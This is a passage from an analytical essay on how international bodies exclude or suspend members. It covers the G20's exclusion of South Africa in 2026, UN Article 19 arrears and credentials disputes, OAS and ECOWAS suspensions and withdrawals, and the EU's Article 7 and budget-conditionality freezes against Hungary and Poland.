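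Many members did object. One source told Fabricius (2025), in *Several G20 members privately objected to the US excluding SA*, that the European Union, the African Union, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, China, Canada and Brazil had asked for South Africa to be included. According to another source, the American sherpa answered that the decision was final. But every other member had attended the meeting, according to the State Department's list in LatestLY (2025). South Africa opposed a boycott. It called on the others to take a clear stance and suspended its own G20 work for 2026, according to the Deutsche Afrika Stiftung's *Press Review CW 51/2025* (2025).

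Objections continued through 2026. In June a South African envoy, Anil Sooklal, said that no one country had the right to change the G20's makeup (ANI, *South Africa Envoy Criticizes US Over G20 Exclusion*, 2026). The BRICS ministers had said almost exactly the same in Russia's defence 12 years earlier. In October the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, publicly urged Trump to invite South Africa (Channel Africa, *SA should be at G20 summit*, 2026). By then South Africa had stopped pressing. Its ambassador in Washington, Roelf Meyer, said that it had moved on and was already talking to the United Kingdom, the host for 2027. South Africa still planned to attend the G20's business forum in Washington (Fabricius, *SA has moved on from Trump's G20 summit snub, says Roelf Meyer*, 2026).

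Poland gained from the American presidency. Rubio wrote that it would take its "rightful place in the G20", and at first it was the only country with full guest participation, which let it join meetings at every level. Poland remains a guest for now, but the United States wants to make it a permanent member, and Euronews' *Polen bald in der G20?* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Donald Tusk claimed support from London and India. A host can evidently invite a country for a year, but the existing members decide on permanent membership by consensus, as they did when they admitted the African Union. Spain is still only a guest after many years of invitations.

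A week before the Miami summit of 14 and 15 December, South Africa was still excluded. EUalive's *Which non-member countries did Trump invite to the 2026 G20 Summit* (2026) listed 16 guest countries, including Poland, Kenya and Nigeria. The United States had invited Putin, who was sending Lavrov, but had not invited Zelensky. A Trump adviser explained that Russia was a member and Ukraine was not. Averre (2026), in *The Rules of Trump's G20 Depend on Who's Asking*, pointed out that South Africa had been excluded despite being a member, while the guests had been invited without being members. European governments kept meeting Russia in the G20. In October their diplomats objected to posing for a group photo with Lavrov, and the United States cancelled it, according to Euronews' *US cancels G20 photo after EU diplomats object to Russia's Lavrov* (2026).

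There is little sign that exclusion changed the country's policies. South Africa continued its genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, one of Trump's main grievances, and still rejected his allegations. The United States had also begun to phase out funding for South Africa's HIV programme and had announced the country's suspension from the main US trade programme for Africa. These losses were surely heavier than a year without G20 meetings.

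### Does informality help enforcement?

The case for informality is that it lets members act quickly and denies the offender's friends a veto. The G7 acted three days after Russia completed its annexation of Crimea, whereas a state that wants to suspend a treaty over a material breach must normally wait at least three months after notifying the other parties. But informality also allows a host to exclude a member without showing that it has broken a rule.

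| Case | Host | Who wanted exclusion | What the other members did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, G8, 2014 | Russia | All seven others | None disagreed | The seven met without Russia |
| Russia, G20, 2014 | Australia | The host raised the idea | The BRICS objected | Russia attended |
| Russia, G20, 2022 | Indonesia | The United States and some allies | China and the host refused | Russia attended |
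| South Africa, G20, 2026 | United States | The host | Many objected, but all came to the first meeting | The host kept South Africa out |

In all three G20 cases the host's final decision stood. The other members could have overruled the United States in 2026 by refusing to attend, as the G7 had refused to go to Sochi. But a boycott would have needed many governments to act together, and even South Africa did not want one. A government that stayed away alone would have lost its own seat for the year and probably achieved nothing.

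The G20 presidency rotates every year, which limits the damage a host can do. South Africa expects to attend in 2027, so its exclusion will probably last one year. Rotation also makes exclusion a weaker punishment, because an offender can wait for a friendlier host. The G7 kept Russia out for much longer because the other members still agreed on excluding it, even when one American president did not.

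If both clubs had required the host to invite every member unless two-thirds of the others voted to exclude it, Russia would still have lost its place in the G8, by seven votes to none. It would probably have kept its place in the G20, where excluding it would have taken 13 votes from the 19 other members. The G7 countries, the European Union and Australia have only nine votes between them, so they would have needed four more from Argentina, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Turkey. The rule would clearly have changed the outcome only for South Africa.

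## Losing a vote or a seat while staying a member: the United Nations

Unlike the G8 and the G20, the UN has written rules for punishing a member. Its founding treaty, the UN Charter of 1945, provides for three increasingly severe measures.

| Charter article | Ground | Who decides | What the state loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Unpaid dues of at least two years' contributions | Nobody needs to, but the General Assembly can grant an exemption | Its vote in the General Assembly |
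| 5 | The Security Council has taken preventive or enforcement action against the state | The General Assembly by two-thirds, if the Security Council recommends it | The rights of membership, until the Security Council restores them |
| 6 | Persistent violation of the Charter's principles | The General Assembly by two-thirds, if the Security Council recommends it | Its membership |

Each of the 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. The Security Council has 15 members, and five of them (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) sit permanently and can veto its decisions. Because Articles 5 and 6 require the Council's recommendation, a permanent member can block its own suspension or expulsion, and that of any state it wants to protect. The other members cannot remove this obstacle by amending the Charter, since all five permanent members must ratify any amendment. The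 UN has never suspended or expelled a state under either article.

### Two years of unpaid dues

Losing the Assembly vote under Article 19 is a demotion, and the Security Council has no part in it. The UN bills its members each January for the regular budget and bills them separately for peacekeeping. Members should pay within 30 days, but only a minority do, according to ISHR, a human rights group.

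Suppose a state owes $10 million a year and stops paying at the start of 2024.

- On 1 January 2025 it owes $10 million. The limit is two years' dues, or $20 million, so it can still vote.
- On 1 January 2026 it owes $20 million, which equals its dues for 2024 and 2025, and it loses its vote. A payment of one dollar would bring it back under the limit.
- If it pays only that dollar, it owes almost $30 million on 1 January 2027 and must pay about $10 million to vote again.

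From then on, the state can keep its vote by paying each year's dues, without ever clearing the old debt of nearly $20 million. Article 19 therefore limits how far a debt can grow but does little to recover it. The payment needed to restore a vote also varies widely. Of the ten countries over the limit in January 2021, Iran had to pay at least $16,251,298 and Niger only $6,733 (Africanews, 2021).

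A state that cannot pay for reasons beyond its control can ask for an exemption. The procedure treats it differently from a state that refuses to pay, as Chayes and Chayes would advise. The state must apply at least two weeks before the yearly session of the Committee on Contributions. The Committee reviews the request, and the General Assembly then decides. In October 2025 the Assembly accepted that Bolivia and São Tomé and Príncipe could not pay, and let both vote until the end of its 80th session in September 2026.

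The Secretary-General counted four states over the limit in his letter of 3 September 2025. ISHR lists four: Afghanistan, Bolivia, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Venezuela, which owes the equivalent of nearly 16 years' dues. By early February 2026, nine states, including Venezuela, had no vote, according to Report's *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026). Losing its vote has not persuaded Venezuela to pay, though it blames American sanctions for blocking its payments.

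### When the debtors were great powers

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union, France and about a dozen other countries refused to pay for peacekeeping in the Middle East and the Congo. The Soviet Union argued that only the Security Council could authorise such forces. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that the costs were UN expenses, which members have to share, but the Soviet Union still did not pay.

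By late 1964 the Soviet debt had passed the limit, and the United States insisted that Article 19 applied. The Soviet Union replied that a member in arrears does not lose its vote automatically. The McGill Law Journal's *Case Comment* (1965) examined this argument. Many governments feared that the Soviet Union would leave if it lost its vote, so the Assembly avoided voting. Its president consulted members in private and announced decisions that nobody objected to. The Assembly could do only the most necessary business this way.

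The Assembly adjourned in February 1965 and left the problem to private negotiations and a 33-member committee. When it met again in September, it endorsed the committee's recommendation not to apply the penalty to these debts. The Secretary-General, U Thant, asked for voluntary contributions instead, according to the newspaper report *Non-Paying U.N. Members Absolved* (1965). The American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, had already warned that if other members could refuse to pay for particular activities, the United States would claim the same right.

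Permanent members have no veto over Article 19, but the other members were still unwilling to apply it to two permanent members. The article's text made the penalty automatic, but in practice the Assembly had to be willing to enforce it.

The United States is now the largest debtor. Its share is 22 percent of the regular budget and 26.15 percent of the peacekeeping budget. Together these come to about $2.2 billion a year, based on the 2026 figures in the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), so the two-year limit is a little over $4 billion in arrears.

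The United States paid the UN nothing in 2025 and $160 million in February 2026, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). Eugene Chen, a former UN official, had estimated in casquebleu's *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (2025) that the country would have to pay around $1 billion to keep its vote in 2027. In September 2026 the UN announced that it had received another $725 million for the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping, which brought the total to $987 million. A UN spokesman said the United States no longer risked losing its vote in 2027, the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported.

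At the end of September the United States still owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. It had paid roughly the minimum needed to keep its Assembly vote, which suggests that Article 19 had some effect. But the payment may also have been a response to the UN being close to running out of money, and the American government had not explained the payment when KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt* (2026) appeared in August. The threatened penalty was small, because Article 19 affects only voting in the Assembly. Gabon lost its Assembly vote in January 2023 while serving on the Security Council, where it could still vote. The United States would also have kept its Security Council veto.

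### South Africa's credentials

Each delegation to the Assembly brings credentials, papers in which its government names its representatives. A Credentials Committee of nine members checks them, and the Assembly votes on its report. The committee normally checks little more than whether the right official has signed. But because the Security Council takes no part in this process, opponents of apartheid, South Africa's system of racial rule, saw that they could use it against the South African government.

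From 1970 the Assembly rejected South Africa's credentials every year, but its delegates kept speaking and voting. Edvard Hambro, the Assembly's president in 1970, had ruled that the decision's wording did not unseat them. On 30 September 1974 the Assembly rejected the credentials again, this time on the recommendation of its Credentials Committee, by 98 votes to 23 with 14 abstentions. The delegation voted unchallenged minutes later, according to NZPA-Reuter's *S.A. expected in U.N*. The Assembly also asked the Security Council to review South Africa's relationship with the UN.

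On 30 October ten of the Council's 15 members voted to recommend expulsion under Article 6. Britain, France and the United States vetoed the resolution, the first time three permanent members had cast vetoes together.

The African states then returned to the Assembly, where their spokesman, Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania, asked on 12 November what the rejection of the credentials meant in practice. The UN General Assembly's *2281st Plenary Meeting* (1974) records the answer of the Assembly's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, who was Algeria's foreign minister. He reasoned that the Assembly had refused the credentials so consistently that it would refuse those of any delegation the South African government sent, and that this was the same as refusing to let the delegation take part. He left open South Africa's status as a member, which he agreed was a matter for the Security Council. The United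 States challenged the ruling, and the Assembly upheld it by 91 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions.

The American ambassador, John Scali, relied on a 1970 opinion by the UN's legal counsel. The counsel had reasoned that taking part in Assembly meetings is one of the main rights of membership, and that Article 5 sets the conditions for suspending it. Rejecting credentials that are in proper form, when no rival government claims the seat, would suspend the state without meeting those conditions. Scali added that no majority, however large, could change the Charter in this way.

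Some governments that wanted to punish South Africa agreed with him. Australia had voted for expulsion in the Security Council two weeks earlier but voted against Bouteflika's ruling. Canada also thought South Africa was more likely to change if it had to keep listening to criticism in the Assembly. Kenya replied that the Assembly was only applying its own rules of procedure. Nepal voted for the ruling on the understanding that it did not suspend South Africa.

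The objectors had the better legal case, because a delegation that cannot speak, make proposals or vote has lost what suspension would take from it in the Assembly. Even so, the ruling held for almost 20 years, until South Africa returned in June 1994 after its first election open to all races. It had remained a member and in principle still owed its dues, but it had stopped paying them. In 1995 the Assembly excused it from paying for the years of its exclusion. A suspended member may fail to perform duties it still has in law, and the other members may later excuse it from them.

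It is hard to say whether exclusion from the Assembly helped to end apartheid. The system lasted until the early 1990s, and by then South Africa also faced an arms embargo, economic sanctions and resistance at home.

The Assembly has not since used credentials to exclude a government that had no rival for its seat. Opponents of Israel tried to do so in the 1980s, and members of the UN's nuclear agency had similar disputes.

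### One seat, two governments

Credentials also matter when two governments claim the same seat. In 2021 the army seized power in Myanmar and the Taliban in Afghanistan. Both tried to send new ambassadors to the UN, but the envoys of the governments they had overthrown wanted to stay.

In December 2021 the Credentials Committee, which included China, Russia and the United States, put off a decision on who would represent Afghanistan and Myanmar. The Assembly approved the delay without a vote, which left the existing envoys in place. It had done the same when the Taliban first ruled Afghanistan, from 1996 to 2001 (Euronews, 2021). A year later the Assembly postponed the decision again, along with one on rival claims to Libya's seat, according to Cyprus Mail's *U.N. shelves bid by Afghan Taliban, Myanmar junta for representation* (2022). Both countries came up again in the committee's *Report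 of the Credentials Committee* (2025).

Postponement is convenient because governments don't have to agree that anyone has broken a rule. It keeps the new rulers out, while the state remains a member and its old envoys can normally vote. But those envoys represent a government that no longer collects taxes or runs the country, so they cannot make the new rulers pay the state's dues or carry out its other obligations.

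### Suspension from the Human Rights Council

The Assembly has more power over the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 states that it created in 2006 and whose members it elects. Under the founding resolution, the Assembly can suspend a Council member that commits gross and systematic violations of human rights. Suspension requires a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, and no state can veto it. A suspended state remains a full member of the UN.

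The Assembly first used this power on 1 March 2011, when it agreed without a vote to suspend Libya because Muammar Gaddafi's government was violently suppressing an uprising. Gaddafi kept fighting until rebels backed by NATO air strikes overthrew him. The Assembly restored Libya's rights that November, by 123 votes to 4 with 6 abstentions, after a change of government that the suspension had not caused.

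Russia's suspension was more contested. On 7 April 2022, after the discovery of murdered civilians in Bucha, a Ukrainian town that Russian troops had occupied, the Assembly suspended Russia by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. Russia had warned other governments that it would consider even an abstention unfriendly. Under the Assembly's rules, abstentions do not count as votes, so the majority was 79 percent. If they had counted, it would have been 53 percent and the motion would have failed.

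Russia's delegate called the decision illegitimate and announced the same day that Russia was leaving the Human Rights Council, although its term ran until the end of 2023. Ukraine's ambassador answered that you do not resign after you have been fired. In May the Assembly elected the Czech Republic to fill the vacancy. Russia kept its veto in the Security Council and continued the war. It was still bound by the human rights treaties it had joined, because those obligations did not depend on its seat. Russia evidently still wanted a seat on the Human Rights Council, because it stood for election again in October 2023. It lost, with 83 votes.

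## Suspending a government that then leaves: the Organization of American States

When Russia left the Human Rights Council in 2022, it gave up one seat but stayed in the UN. Several governments in the Americas and West Africa have responded to a suspension, or the threat of one, by withdrawing their countries entirely from the organisation concerned.

The Organization of American States (OAS) was founded in 1948 and is based in Washington. At its largest, it included all 35 independent states of the Americas. One of its purposes is to promote representative democracy, and its suspension rules mainly target coups. The other members may therefore suspend a state whose government they do not recognise, and then have to decide whether that government can withdraw it from the OAS.

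### Diplomacy first, then two-thirds of all members

The founding treaty originally had no clause on suspension or expulsion. A 1992 amendment added a power to suspend, but not to expel, in what is now Article 9 of the *Charter of the Organization of American States* (1997). Members can suspend a state whose democratically constituted government has been overthrown by force, but only after diplomacy has failed. Two-thirds of member states must vote for the suspension at a special session of the General Assembly. The state then immediately loses its right to take part in the Assembly, the councils and all other OAS bodies. It must keep fulfilling its obligations to the organisation, and the other members must keep trying to restore democracy there through diplomacy. Lifting the suspension also takes a two-thirds vote.

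The threshold is based on all members, not just those voting, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. With 35 members, a suspension needs 24 votes in favour, and 12 states can prevent it. Twelve states could also keep a suspended member out after it had restored democracy.

The *Inter-American Democratic Charter*, which the OAS General Assembly adopted in 2001, sets out the procedure:

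1. Any member, or the Secretary General, can ask the Permanent Council, on which every member has an ambassador, to assess an "unconstitutional alteration" that seriously impairs democracy in a member state.
2. The Council can try diplomacy. If that fails, or if the matter is urgent, it must call a special session of the General Assembly.
3. If the Assembly finds that there has been an "unconstitutional interruption" of democracy and that diplomacy has failed, it suspends the state by a two-thirds vote. The state remains bound by its obligations, "in particular its human rights obligations".
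4. Once the situation is resolved, any member or the Secretary General can propose lifting the suspension.

The change of wording between the first and third steps matters because the text provides for suspension only after an interruption of democracy. A coup is plainly an interruption, but an elected president who takes over the courts and jails opponents may only alter democracy. Such a president could also point out that the Democratic Charter is a resolution, whereas the treaty allows suspension only after an overthrow by force and limits the OAS to the powers it expressly confers. The OAS's legal committee has answered that members designed the Democratic Charter to "update, interpret and apply" the treaty. Members have never tested this reading by suspending an elected government.

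### Cuba: the government excluded, the state still a member

In January 1962, three years after the Cuban revolution, the foreign ministers of the American states met in Punta del Este, Uruguay. They declared that a Marxist-Leninist government was incompatible with the inter-American system and excluded "the present Government of Cuba" from it. Fourteen of the 21 members, exactly two-thirds, voted in favour, Cuba voted against, and six abstained. Cuba technically remained a member but could not send representatives. Steininger regards this as expulsion in practice and as a political use of a sanction for which no legal procedure existed.

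The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, the OAS body that examines complaints, kept reporting on Cuba because the ministers had excluded only the Cuban government, and the state was still bound by its obligations. Cuba denied that the Commission had any authority over it and did not cooperate.

Cuba could have met the implied condition for return only by giving up its political system, and the Soviet Union was meanwhile supplying it with trade and aid. In June 2009 the OAS General Assembly cancelled the 1962 suspension, although Cuba was still a socialist one-party state. The Assembly left it to Cuba to request talks about taking part again, which Cuba has never done.

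### Honduras: suspended in 2009, reinstated in 2011

On 28 June 2009 Honduran soldiers seized President Manuel Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica. The OAS gave the new rulers three days to restore him. They refused, and announced that Honduras was leaving the organisation. The other members ignored the announcement because they did not recognise the new government. Within a week of the coup, after Zelaya had spoken to the Assembly, they voted unanimously to suspend Honduras.

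Honduras lost its seat, but the measures that others took alongside the suspension hurt it more. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank held back loans, the United States and the European Union cut aid, and Venezuela stopped supplying oil on easy credit. The economy shrank that year, though the world recession was also a cause.

The new rulers held out anyway, and Zelaya's term expired without his return to office. In November 2009 Honduras held an election that had been scheduled before the coup. The winner, Porfirio Lobo, wanted foreign recognition and could meet the OAS's conditions without giving up the presidency. Venezuela and Colombia brokered an agreement that he and Zelaya signed in May 2011. It let Zelaya come home without facing prosecution, allowed his supporters to form a political party, and committed the government to protecting human rights. Zelaya returned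 within days. On 1 June the Assembly voted 32 to 1 to restore Honduras's rights. Ecuador voted against because nobody had been punished for the coup.

Steininger treats Honduras as a success for suspension combined with continued diplomacy, and as evidence that suspension can encourage political change at home. This fairly describes how Honduras regained its membership, but the members had demanded that Zelaya return to power, and he did not. The suspension gave the next government a reason to settle with him. That settlement had lasting effects, since the party his supporters founded won the presidency in 2021 with his wife, Xiomara Castro, as its candidate.

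### Venezuela: a notice that two governments disputed

Members first invoked the Democratic Charter in 2002, after an attempted coup against Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez. In 2016 the country's opposition-led National Assembly asked the OAS to apply it to his successor, Nicolás Maduro. In April 2017 the Permanent Council voted to call a meeting of foreign ministers about Venezuela. Venezuela's foreign minister, Delcy Rodríguez, announced the same day that her country would leave, and it gave formal notice within days.

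Maduro's critics did not have the votes to suspend Venezuela. In June 2018 a resolution preparing the way for suspension passed by 19 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, but suspension itself needed 24 votes. A government under threat still has reasons to leave before it is suspended. Steininger argues that withdrawing lets it save face, limit the damage to its finances and reputation, and present the departure to its own public in its own way.

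Under Article 143, the OAS treaty stops applying to a departing state two years after the General Secretariat receives its notice, which for Venezuela meant late April 2019. In January of that year, the National Assembly declared Maduro's re-election illegitimate and recognised its own president, Juan Guaidó, as interim head of state. Guaidó told the OAS that Venezuela was staying. On 9 April the Permanent Council voted 18 to 9, with 6 abstentions, to accept the National Assembly's envoy as Venezuela's representative.

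The default rule in the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, so Guaidó acted in time if he could speak for Venezuela. If Maduro alone could speak for it, Venezuela left the OAS that month. Maduro controlled the army and the ministries, and such control is the usual test of who governs a country. Guaidó's claim rested on the constitution and on recognition by dozens of other governments. Suspending Venezuela would have taken more than eighteen votes, but eighteen were enough to decide who represented it and, in effect, whether it remained a member. The opposition dissolved Guaidó's interim government at the end of 2022, which left the seat empty.

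In January 2026 American forces raided Caracas, and Delcy Rodríguez, who had announced the withdrawal in 2017, became interim president. The OAS still counts Venezuela as a member, as its Secretary General, Albert Ramdin, confirmed in June (Milder, *OEA, “lista” para apoyar comicios en Venezuela*, 2026). In September he said that Venezuela did not need to rejoin and only had to name a representative (Diario Primicia, *OEA insta a Venezuela a nombrar un representante para retomar su participación*, 2026). He admitted that Venezuela did not seem to be planning to name one, though he hinted at private talks. In October Venezuela returned with full rights to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, so the new government is not avoiding international bodies in general (De La Cruz, *Venezuela re-enters the Inter-Parliamentary Union with full rights*, 2026).

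### Nicaragua: gone before anyone suspended it

President Daniel Ortega's government arrested the main opposition candidates before Nicaragua's election of November 2021. The OAS General Assembly declared that the election had no democratic legitimacy. Twenty-five states voted for that resolution, one more than a suspension would have required. A week later Nicaragua gave notice that it was leaving. In April 2022 it seized the OAS office in Managua and declared that it was no longer a member. The OAS insisted on the full two-year notice period, and Nicaragua's membership ended in November 2023.

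The other members could have suspended Nicaragua at any time during those two years but never did. By then a suspension would only have excluded it from meetings it had stopped attending. It would also have raised the unsettled question of whether an unfair election counts as an interruption of democracy.

### The duties that outlast departure

In 2019, Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights what obligations a state still has after leaving. Salas Cruz (2023) connects the request to Venezuela, which had denounced the American Convention on Human Rights, the region's main human rights treaty, in 2012 and the OAS Charter in 2017. The court answered in *Advisory Opinion OC-26/20* (2020).

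Under the final clause of Article 143, a departing state ceases to belong to the OAS "after it has fulfilled the obligations arising from the present Charter". This could mean that a state remains a member until it has met every obligation, or that it leaves after two years but remains bound by some obligations. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights chose the second reading. It also concluded that the clause covers more than matters such as unpaid dues, because the wording is general and protecting human rights is among the treaty's purposes.

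Much of the opinion applies the Vienna Convention's default rules to human rights. For example, the bans on torture, slavery and enforced disappearance, which no state may set aside, still bind a state that has left. It must also obey the UN Charter and every inter-American human rights treaty it has ratified and not separately withdrawn from.

The opinion's main addition is that the obligations "arising" from the OAS Charter include complying with the human rights bodies' decisions, so a state cannot escape a judgment by leaving. It must still pay any compensation the Court has ordered and make its best efforts to follow the Commission's recommendations.

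Suppose a state that accepts the Court's jurisdiction denounces both the American Convention and the OAS Charter on 1 January 2030. The Convention requires one year's notice and the Charter two. If police torture a prisoner in mid-2030, the Court can still hear the case, and the state will owe any compensation the Court orders even after it has left. If the torture happens in mid-2031, the Court can no longer apply the Convention, but the Commission can still examine a complaint under the American Declaration of 1948, which binds every OAS member. If it happens in mid-2032, it is still just as illegal, but the victim has no regional body to complain to.

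One judge dissented from the opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, and another dissented in part. The opinion is also not entirely consistent. The court decides that a state leaves after two years, but it also asks the other members to make sure that the state "does not consider itself disengaged" until it has met its human rights obligations.

The opinion also asks the other members to examine a departing state's motives. It says they should object if, for example, the state is leaving to avoid a ruling or while its democratic institutions are breaking down. They should also admit asylum seekers from the country and use diplomacy to bring the state back. But the opinion does not give them the power to refuse the notice.

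Nicaragua had not withdrawn from the American Convention when it left the OAS, so the Court could still hear cases against it. Nicaragua's government has largely ignored the Court's rulings. In June 2026 the OAS secretariat was still expressing concern about political prisoners in Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, according to El Carabobeño's *La OEA reconoce la necesidad de restaurar la democracia* (2026).

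### Three departures from ECOWAS

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) had 15 members when a series of coups began in Mali in 2020. Its rules resemble those of the OAS. Members can suspend a state from their decision-making bodies after a coup, and the suspended state must keep paying its dues. ECOWAS suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after soldiers took power there.

ECOWAS also imposed much harsher measures. In January 2022 it closed its members' borders with Mali, stopped most trade and froze Malian state assets, because the military rulers wanted to delay elections for years. It lifted these sanctions in July after the rulers promised elections by early 2024, which they never held. After the coup in Niger in July 2023, ECOWAS imposed similar sanctions and threatened to invade. Mali and Burkina Faso sided with Niger, and the three formed a defence pact, the Alliance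 of Sahel States.

On 28 January 2024, Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced that they were leaving ECOWAS immediately. The treaty requires a year's notice, so ECOWAS continued to treat them as members. It lifted most of its sanctions on Niger that February and sent mediators, but the three left in January 2025. They complained of inhumane sanctions, foreign influence over ECOWAS and a lack of help against jihadist groups. Mali and Burkina Faso had stayed for two years or more while suspended, which suggests that the sanctions and the threat of invasion drove them out more than losing their seats did. Guinea, which ECOWAS also suspended after a coup but never threatened with invasion, did not leave with them.

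The three countries also lost fairly little by leaving. They stayed in a separate West African currency union, which gave them free trade and free movement with several of their neighbours. To protect ordinary people and traders, ECOWAS asked its remaining members to keep admitting the three countries' citizens and goods for the time being. This also let the military governments keep much of what they would otherwise have lost.

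### When suspended states return

Honduras returned because a new president could accept the conditions and stay in office. For Maduro, Ortega and the Sahel's military rulers, accepting meant risking their power in a free election. G in the deterrence condition was therefore their hold on office, which no organisation can easily outweigh by withholding meetings, loans or trade. All three Sahel governments have since given their leaders five-year terms without an election. A suspension therefore seems more likely to end in reinstatement when power is due to change hands anyway, though there are too few cases to prove this.

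Whether a withdrawal takes effect can also depend on how the other members view the government announcing it. The OAS disregarded the withdrawal announced by Honduras's coup leaders because it did not recognise them, so the country was still a member when Lobo wanted to return. ECOWAS had suspended the Sahel governments for taking power illegally, yet it accepted their withdrawal notices as valid. Refusing would have formally kept the three countries as members, but ECOWAS could not in practice have made their rulers attend, pay or obey.

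## Withholding votes or withholding money: the European Union, Poland and Hungary

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger could leave ECOWAS and keep much of the trade they had as members. Poland and Hungary had far more to lose by leaving the European Union (EU), whose 27 members share a single market, a set of laws and a budget that sends large sums to the poorer members. Both governments quarrelled with the EU for years over the independence of their courts, and Hungary's also quarrelled with it over corruption. Any member can leave under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, but neither country did. Hungary stayed even under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 to 2026, whose government gave notice in 2025 that it would leave the International Criminal Court.

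The other members were therefore dealing with governments that wanted to stay in the Union. They could withhold a government's vote or its money. They have never taken away a government's vote, but they froze well over €100 billion.

### Three steps towards losing a vote

The EU's heaviest sanction against a member is in Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, which protects the values listed in Article 2, among them democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Governments agreed on Article 7 in 1997, when the EU had 15 members and was preparing to admit countries from the former communist bloc. A few years later they added a preliminary warning stage.

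The European Commission is the EU's executive. Ministers from the member governments vote in the Council of the EU, and the presidents and prime ministers meet as the European Council. The elected European Parliament must consent to a warning and to a finding of breach.

1. **Warning.** A third of the members, the Parliament or the Commission can propose it. After hearing the accused state, the Council can decide by a four-fifths majority that there is a "clear risk of a serious breach" of the EU's values.
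2. **Finding of breach.** A third of the members or the Commission can propose it. The European Council can then find a "serious and persistent breach", but only unanimously.
3. **Loss of rights.** The Council can then suspend some of the state's rights, including its vote in the Council. This takes 72 percent of the other members, representing 65 percent of their combined population.

The accused state has no vote at any stage and does not count towards the thresholds, which leaves 26 governments. A warning needs the support of 21 of them. A finding of breach fails if any government votes against it, though an abstention does not block it. A loss of rights needs the support of at least 19.

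Suspending only a state's vote under the treaty would in effect be a demotion, because the state would keep its place in the market and the budget. Its obligations "shall in any case continue to be binding", so it would have to apply new EU laws that the others had passed without it, obey the EU's Court of Justice and keep paying into the budget. The Council could restore its rights by the same majority that removed them, without another unanimous vote.

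### Two accused governments

The Commission opened the procedure against Poland in December 2017, after the ruling Law and Justice party had brought the bodies that appoint and discipline judges under political control. In September 2018 the Parliament opened a case against Hungary by 448 votes to 197, with 48 abstentions. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast. It had 69 percent if abstentions did not count and 65 percent if they did. Hungary challenged the result, and the Court ruled in 2021 that abstentions did not count.

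Each government lost its vote only in its own case, so Poland and Hungary could still vote on each other's, and both promised to veto any finding against the other. Some lawyers suggested proceeding against the two together and barring both from voting in either case. But the treaty excludes only "the Member State in question", and the other governments never tried this approach. Law and Justice lost power in Poland at the end of 2023, but Hungary soon had another protector in Robert Fico, who had just returned as prime minister of Slovakia. Enlargement had made such a protector easier to find, because the number of other governments that could block a finding of breach had grown from 14 in 1997 to 26 by 2023.

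The Council never voted even on a warning, although blocking one would have taken six governments rather than a single veto. Ministers questioned both countries at repeated hearings but went no further. They probably disliked judging a colleague whose vote they needed on other business, and saw little point in a warning that could not lead to a penalty. They may also have feared that a failed vote would look like an acquittal.

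### Money by qualified majority

Regulation 2020/2092, usually called the conditionality regulation, has applied since January 2021. It lets the Council suspend EU payments to a member whose breaches of the rule of law affect the EU budget, or seriously risk doing so, "in a sufficiently direct way". Prosecutors who refuse to investigate rigged bids for an EU-funded road endanger EU money, while a ban on a gay pride march does not by itself do so, even if it violates the EU's values.

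The Commission first writes to the government, which has between one and three months to answer. If the answer does not satisfy the Commission, it proposes measures, and the Council normally decides within a month by a qualified majority of 55 percent of the members with 65 percent of the population. The accused state may vote, but blocking the decision requires at least four governments with more than 35 percent of the population, so Poland and Hungary, which together have about a tenth, cannot do it alone. If the Council suspends funds, the accused government must normally still pay the towns, companies and students that the EU programmes were meant to support, out of its own budget if necessary.

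Poland and Hungary could not veto the regulation, because it needed only a majority, so in November 2020 they instead vetoed the EU's seven-year budget and the borrowing for its pandemic recovery fund. They lifted the veto a month later in return for a promise that the Commission would not use the regulation until the Court had ruled on it. This delayed its use by more than a year.

The two governments argued before the Court that the EU had no legal power to pass the regulation, that it evaded the stricter procedure of Article 7, and that "the rule of law" was too vague a standard for a financial penalty. The Court rejected all three arguments on 16 February 2022. It reasoned that Article 7 allows the EU to punish any serious and persistent breach of its values, whereas the regulation protects the budget and applies only where the breach has a genuine link to the handling of EU money. The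 measures must be proportionate to the danger to the budget, and the Council must lift them when that danger ends. The Court also held that the rule of law was not too vague a standard, because its case law had long given the term a definite meaning.

The regulation raises q in the deterrence condition, the chance that the others act once they know of a breach, above its level under Article 7, because no single ally can block a decision. The other members also lose little directly by carrying out the threat. A government that votes to withhold a grant from Hungary gives up nothing of its own, whereas Antigua would have hurt itself by restricting trade with the United States.

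### Hungary's three freezes

The Commission began the procedure against Hungary in April 2022, weeks after Orbán won a fourth election in a row. Hungary promised 17 anti-corruption measures. On 30 November, the Commission announced in a press release, *Commission finds that Hungary has not progressed enough in its reforms* (2022), that the government had not properly carried out central parts of them by the agreed date. The Commission had proposed suspending 65 percent of the funding for three programmes under cohesion policy, the EU's spending on poorer regions. The Council settled on 55 percent, or about €6.3 billion. It also barred new EU funding for the foundations that ran many Hungarian universities, which shut those universities out of the Erasmus+ student exchange and the Horizon Europe research programme.

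The EU froze Hungary's money through three separate channels, though newspapers often give a single figure for the total. The table shows the position in early December 2026. Its rows overlap because the programmes in the first row also had to meet the conditions in the last row.

| Channel | Money blocked | Who can release it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionality regulation | About €6.3 billion, from December 2022 | The Council, on the Commission's proposal | About €2.1 billion expired; the Council released the other €4.2 billion in October 2026 |
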